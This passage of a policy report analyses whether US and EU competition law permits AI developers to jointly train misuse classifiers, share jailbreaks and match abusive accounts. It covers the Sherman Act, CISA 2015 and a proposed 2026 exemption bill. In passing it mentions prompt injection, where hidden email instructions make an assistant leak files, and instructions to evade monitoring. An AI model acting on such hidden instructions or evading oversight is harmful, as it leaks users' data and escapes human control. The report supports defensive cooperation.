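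| Private matching | Which items match | None | Fair, if staff review each match | Ready for accounts, not for reworded prompts |

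## Does competition law permit it?

Developers that train a classifier together, match accounts or exchange synthetic examples would be making agreements with their competitors. In the United States, this would probably be lawful if each developer still decided for itself what to refuse and whom to serve. But the law was not written for such projects, and the penalties for a mistake are severe. Several groups have therefore proposed an exemption, and their proposals have become mixed up with a separate dispute over whether AI companies may agree to slow down.

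### How American courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it in two main ways, as Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. They treat some agreements, including those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, as automatically (or "per se") illegal. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

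If two developers agreed to charge at least $20 a month so that both could afford safety research, a court would rule the agreement illegal without asking what the research achieved. If they instead agreed to build a tool that detects requests for malware, the court would ask how much of the market they control, whether the tool improves their products and whether customers lose any choice.

A legitimate project may also need a restriction that would look suspicious by itself. *Competitor Collaborations in the Age of AI* (Naranjo, Satia and Pfeiffer, 2026) applies the "ancillary restraints" doctrine to such cases, under which the rule of reason covers a restriction reasonably necessary to the project. For example, participants in joint training might promise not to use each other's model updates to build commercial products.

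Exchanging information can break the law too. If rivals know each other's future prices, they can all raise prices without discussing it. Felstead also counts product strategies and data about particular customers as sensitive.

Courts have been more lenient when the purpose is to stop fraud. In a 1925 Supreme Court case, cement manufacturers offered building contractors a fixed price for the cement needed on a particular job. Some contractors ordered the full amount for one job from several manufacturers, then took the surplus if prices rose. The manufacturers exchanged details of these contracts to catch such contractors, and the court found this lawful. An abuser who moves between AI services exploits a similar gap, because each company sees only its own dealings.

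The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules, but state attorneys general and private companies can also sue, and a promise from federal officials not to sue would not bind them. A company that wins receives three times its losses, so an unlawful agreement that cost a start-up $20 million could cost the participants $60 million.

### Where a joint classifier could go wrong

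Participants would exchange mostly technical information. Model updates and attack descriptions contain no prices, though an update might reveal that a developer is gaining users in Brazil. Secure aggregation would therefore reduce the competition risk as well as the privacy risk. Engineers would also need to keep release dates and product plans out of their discussions.

Shared rules on what to refuse would be riskier, because developers compete partly on how often their models refuse. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards, the model became more useful to biologists. If six developers had agreed on one refusal threshold, none could have made that improvement alone.

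In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint research programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. It alleged that the companies had agreed not to compete in using the technology. They settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could share a classifier, but they should not promise to use it in the same way or to refrain from building a better one. Neutral labels such as "exploit development" would let each developer decide for itself what to block.

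A joint refusal to serve particular customers is riskier still, because courts treat some boycotts as automatically illegal. If developer A warns B about a scammer and B investigates before closing the account, B has made its own decision. But if six developers agree to ban anyone two of them have flagged, they have jointly decided whom to serve. Lantern, the child-safety exchange, requires recipients to investigate for themselves, which protects both companies and users.

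Smaller developers might also complain that the group had shut them out. In 1945, the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news cooperative whose members could block their local competitors from joining. But in a 1985 case about a buying cooperative for stationery shops, the court declined to treat an expulsion as automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed to compete.

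If business customers or insurers began to expect a joint classifier, rivals could need access to it to compete. The group could reduce the risk of shutting them out by admitting any developer that met published security standards. Requiring contributions in return for access would discourage free-riding, but a start-up could not meet a minimum of, say, several hundred confirmed misuse cases. Letting small developers pay a fee or supply test cases instead would be easier to defend.

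### Protections that already exist

Felstead expects that most safety collaborations would survive the rule of reason. Developers can improve their chances by using the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research. Participants that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses, which would reduce the $60 million in the earlier example to $20 million.

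The act covers developing and testing technology and exchanging research information, so joint training seems to qualify. But it excludes most agreements about how the participants market or provide their own services, so it would not cover a shared refusal policy.

The Just Security commentary, whose writers come from the Law Reform Institute, argues that the act is of little use for AI security. The act protects people who make or carry out a contract, and researchers who have just found a dangerous weakness have no time to negotiate one. This argument is good for urgent warnings but weaker for a joint classifier, which would need a written contract anyway to settle labels, tests and release rules.

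Developers could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a proposed project. The Just Security article objects that this often takes months, but planning a joint classifier would also take months. In 2000, the department told an electricity research institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange cybersecurity information.

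Companies lost one source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000. The guidelines had included "safety zones", such as one for groups with no more than 20% of a market. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead doubts that these zones would have helped the leading AI developers, but the guidelines also explained how officials would analyse larger projects. According to Felstead, the agencies considered the guidelines outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal.

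In February 2026, the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance and, according to ProMarket, specifically mentioned data sharing and emerging technologies. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, replied that collaboration in AI can promote competition. By August, the agencies had published no guidance on AI security.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies were once just as nervous about sharing signs of cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies not to share them, and announced that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The agencies reasoned that this information is usually technical and differs from prices or business plans, which is also true of most misuse signals.

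But a policy statement could not stop private lawsuits. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain information for cybersecurity purposes. According to the Just Security article, the act may not have changed much about what was legal, but it made the law far clearer.

The exemption has since become unreliable because Congress keeps renewing the act for short periods. The act expired during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). By 23 November 2026, it had lapsed twice and was due to expire again on 11 December (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision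 on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

The act still protects information that companies shared before it expired, but not information they share afterwards. Companies training a classifier jointly would share new updates for years, so a group that relied on the act might have to stop in the middle of a training run.

### Is a jailbreak a cyber threat indicator?

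The 2015 exemption covers "cyber threat indicators", defensive measures and help in dealing with a cybersecurity threat. An indicator can be information that describes how to defeat a security control. A jailbreak defeats a safeguard, so a description of one may seem to qualify.

The other definitions are harder to meet. The act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or its information. A safeguard that stops a chatbot from explaining how to grow a pathogen has a different purpose. When it fails, the chatbot's system keeps working and may lose no data. The act also excludes conduct that only violates a consumer service's terms, as many jailbreaks do.

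Some attacks fit much better. If hidden instructions in an email make an AI assistant forward its owner's files, the attack breaches confidentiality in the ordinary sense. A classifier that detects such instructions might be a defensive measure. A jailbreak used to write ransomware falls in between, because it threatens somebody else's computers.

Lawyers disagree about what the act covers. The Just Security writers conclude that it does not cover the current risks from AI, while Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant exchanges between AI developers. Both views may be right, but for different kinds of attack. Developers could not safely rely on the act for a general misuse classifier, even if Congress renewed it.

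### What the 2026 bill would protect

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to create an exemption for AI. The U.S. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (S. 5105 in the Senate, H.R. 9914 in the House) lists six risks and defines China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as "covered nations".

| Covered risk | What a classifier might detect |
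|---|---|
| A covered nation steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Distillation campaigns and some state-run operations |
| AI substantially helps with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons | Requests for such help |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health | Plans to attack a power grid |
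| People lose much of their ability to oversee or shut down an AI system | Instructions to evade monitoring |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Probably little |
| AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access or use that creates any of these risks or serves a covered nation | Jailbreaks with serious consequences |

Companies could exchange "information or assistance" about these risks. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so the wording appears to cover model updates, the finished classifier, test sets and engineers lent to the coordinator. This wording suits joint training better than a law limited to threat reports would.

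The companies must act in good faith and for an "exclusive purpose", meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the action serves any other purpose. A classifier for biological weapons should meet this test, but one whose training was half about scams would probably fail. Developers would therefore do better to train a separate classifier for each subject and claim the exemption only for subjects that the exemption covers.

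Even a narrow classifier could lead to disputes about its purpose. If it flags fewer harmless requests, it makes each participant's product more attractive. A plaintiff might argue that this is a substantial commercial purpose, although a court could equally see it as a side effect of good security.

A company that receives information must use it for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. It might keep the classifier and its updates with a separate team, record who opens them and forbid that team from training commercial models with them. Selling the classifier as a general moderation product would be hard to reconcile with this condition.

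The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a company would have to show that it more likely than not met the requirements on good faith and purpose. It could still face a lawsuit and would need records of what it shared and why. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a genuine security project if it was likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, developers might replace their separate classifiers with a single joint one and thereby expose every service to the same weakness.

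The bill's sharing provision does not permit companies to exchange price or cost information. Participants in joint training should therefore let the coordinator calculate each one's contribution to the budget, rather than compare with each other what they pay for computing.

### Fraud, child abuse and other gaps

Neither the 2015 act nor the new bill covers misuse in general:

| Misuse | 2015 act | 2026 bill |
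|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make an assistant leak files | Probably covered | Only if this creates a listed risk or serves a covered nation |
| A jailbreak produces ransomware | Arguable | Probably covered if ransomware is an "offensive cyber weapon", which the bill does not define |
| A jailbreak produces help with a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
| Criminals run a romance scam | Unlikely | Not covered |
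| North Korean agents run the same scam | Unlikely | Arguable, as unauthorised use for a covered nation |
| Someone produces child sexual abuse material | Unlikely | Not covered |

The two rows on romance scams would be hard to apply in practice. Developers can rarely tell from a conversation whether the scammer works for a government, so they could not know in advance which examples the exemption covered. The dating-app studio that Anthropic exposed was based in China, but that alone would not show that the state controlled it.

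The bill leaves out classifiers for fraud and child abuse, but that would not make them illegal. Courts would judge them under the ordinary rules, and their purpose should count in their favour. Companies already exchange child-abuse signals through Lantern. However, the developers' lawyers might approve a biological classifier but hesitate over one for scams, even though both would work the same way.

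### An unclear place in the defence bill

The proposal began as an amendment that Representative Bob Latta offered to the annual defence bill in June. That amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have let the Justice Department or the FTC deny the exemption by determining that companies were acting in bad faith or were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts".

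The July bill removed the FTC's role and an official's power to cancel companies' protection with a finding, leaving the Attorney General to persuade a court. This would give companies more certainty, but it would also remove a safeguard that critics of the industry might want.

Reports differ on what happened next. On 15 September, Claims Journal carried a Bloomberg report in which an unnamed person said that the proposal had become part of the defence bill. Two days later, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, Gold (2026) wrote that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year, but the word "sought" in the headline suggests that the exemption's place in the bill was not certain.

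By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The exemption is still only a proposal, because Congress has to agree on a single text and could drop the exemption even if one version contains it. Business groups want to renew the 2015 act through the same bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*), so both measures may depend on one negotiation.

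### Sharing signals and slowing down

Much of the argument over an exemption is about issues other than misuse detection. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked that rivals be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development, but a joint classifier does not require anyone to delay a model.

Sharing jailbreaks is legally very different from agreeing to pause AI development. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) explains that a court might treat a joint pause as a restriction on output, which is normally illegal per se. Good intentions might not help. An engineering society that had banned its members from competing on price argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety, but in 1978 the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. Developers that share jailbreaks still compete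 with each other, so they do not need to argue that competition is dangerous.

Yet the July bill covers both activities. A separate provision would let companies agree to delay or limit the development, release or "use" of AI to reduce a covered risk, if they first notified the Justice Department. Its wording might also cover an agreement to refuse certain biology requests, since that would limit how people use AI.

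The bill is less clear about boycotts. Its explicit warning that it does not permit them applies only to the provision on sharing. The sponsors' summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists boycotts as illegal without that distinction. Developers would be unwise to treat the warning's limited scope as permission to ban customers jointly.

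Combining the two activities has made the exemption more controversial. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson responded to calls for a slowdown by saying everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption. Giving his personal opinion, he argued that the regulations would keep out new competitors. The administration has also called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, meaning that it sees safety as a pretext for protecting the largest companies.

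That suspicion is reasonable when the same few companies propose the rules, design the tests and seek protection for working together. It could also apply to a joint classifier if regulators required one and only the founders could obtain it. But the suspicion doesn't show that Ferguson opposes sharing signals. A month earlier, he had called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and seen greater risks in the supply of chips and power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026).

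Supporters of the bill include Google, the health sector's ISAC and several AI safety groups, according to *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). One supporter, the think tank American Compass, acknowledges that information sharing between rivals can harm competition but believes the bill limits that danger.

The strongest evidence that legal uncertainty deters sharing comes from people with a stake in the question. The Frontier Model Forum's director told Congress that antitrust concerns had held back its members, and the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors, reports hearing the same from AI company employees. The International Center for Law & Economics adds that the main harm is the projects that companies abandon before anyone hears of them. This is plausible but hard to check, because a company may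 blame the law for dropping a project it never wanted.

Others see less need for a new law. OpenAI said in September that it needed no waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law permits more coordination than the debate suggests. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks since 2025 without an exemption.

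For a joint classifier, the second view is more convincing. The project would be planned, technical and governed by a contract, so existing protections suit it well. An exemption would help most with urgent warnings, when an engineer needs to call a rival the same day. Congress could create that exemption by passing the sharing provision without the one on delays.

### Europe applies its own test

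An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition, and it can apply to American companies that carry out an agreement in Europe. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

A case about diesel cars suggests which kinds of cooperation competition law allows. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed, at technical meetings about cleaning exhaust gases, not to compete by cleaning them better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The Commission did accept the companies' joint development of software that controlled the dose of cleaning fluid. AI developers could similarly build a detector together, but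 they could not agree that none of them would improve on it.

Competition law treats joint research favourably. The EU's 2023 regulation on research agreements, which Felstead quotes, recognises that cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills or assets, as developers that have seen different attacks would. But competitors qualify for this treatment automatically only if their combined market share is no more than 25%, and the six largest American developers would probably exceed that.

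Developers could still justify the project under Article 101(3), which sets four conditions. The agreement must bring technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only indispensable restrictions, and leave enough competition. Indispensability could be the hardest to prove. If developers could get nearly the same results by exchanging synthetic examples, they would struggle to defend any restriction that only joint training required.

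European judges have sometimes been more receptive to public-interest arguments than the American court was in the engineers' case. In 2002, the EU's highest court upheld a Dutch rule against partnerships between lawyers and accountants because it served the proper practice of law. But the court held in 2023 that this reasoning cannot justify an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. The reasoning might therefore help developers defend shared security standards for participants, but probably not a joint ban on customers.

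Companies normally have to assess their own agreements under Article 101. For new questions, they can ask the Commission for an informal guidance letter. Developers could request one before the first round of training, describing what they would share and which decisions each would make on its own.
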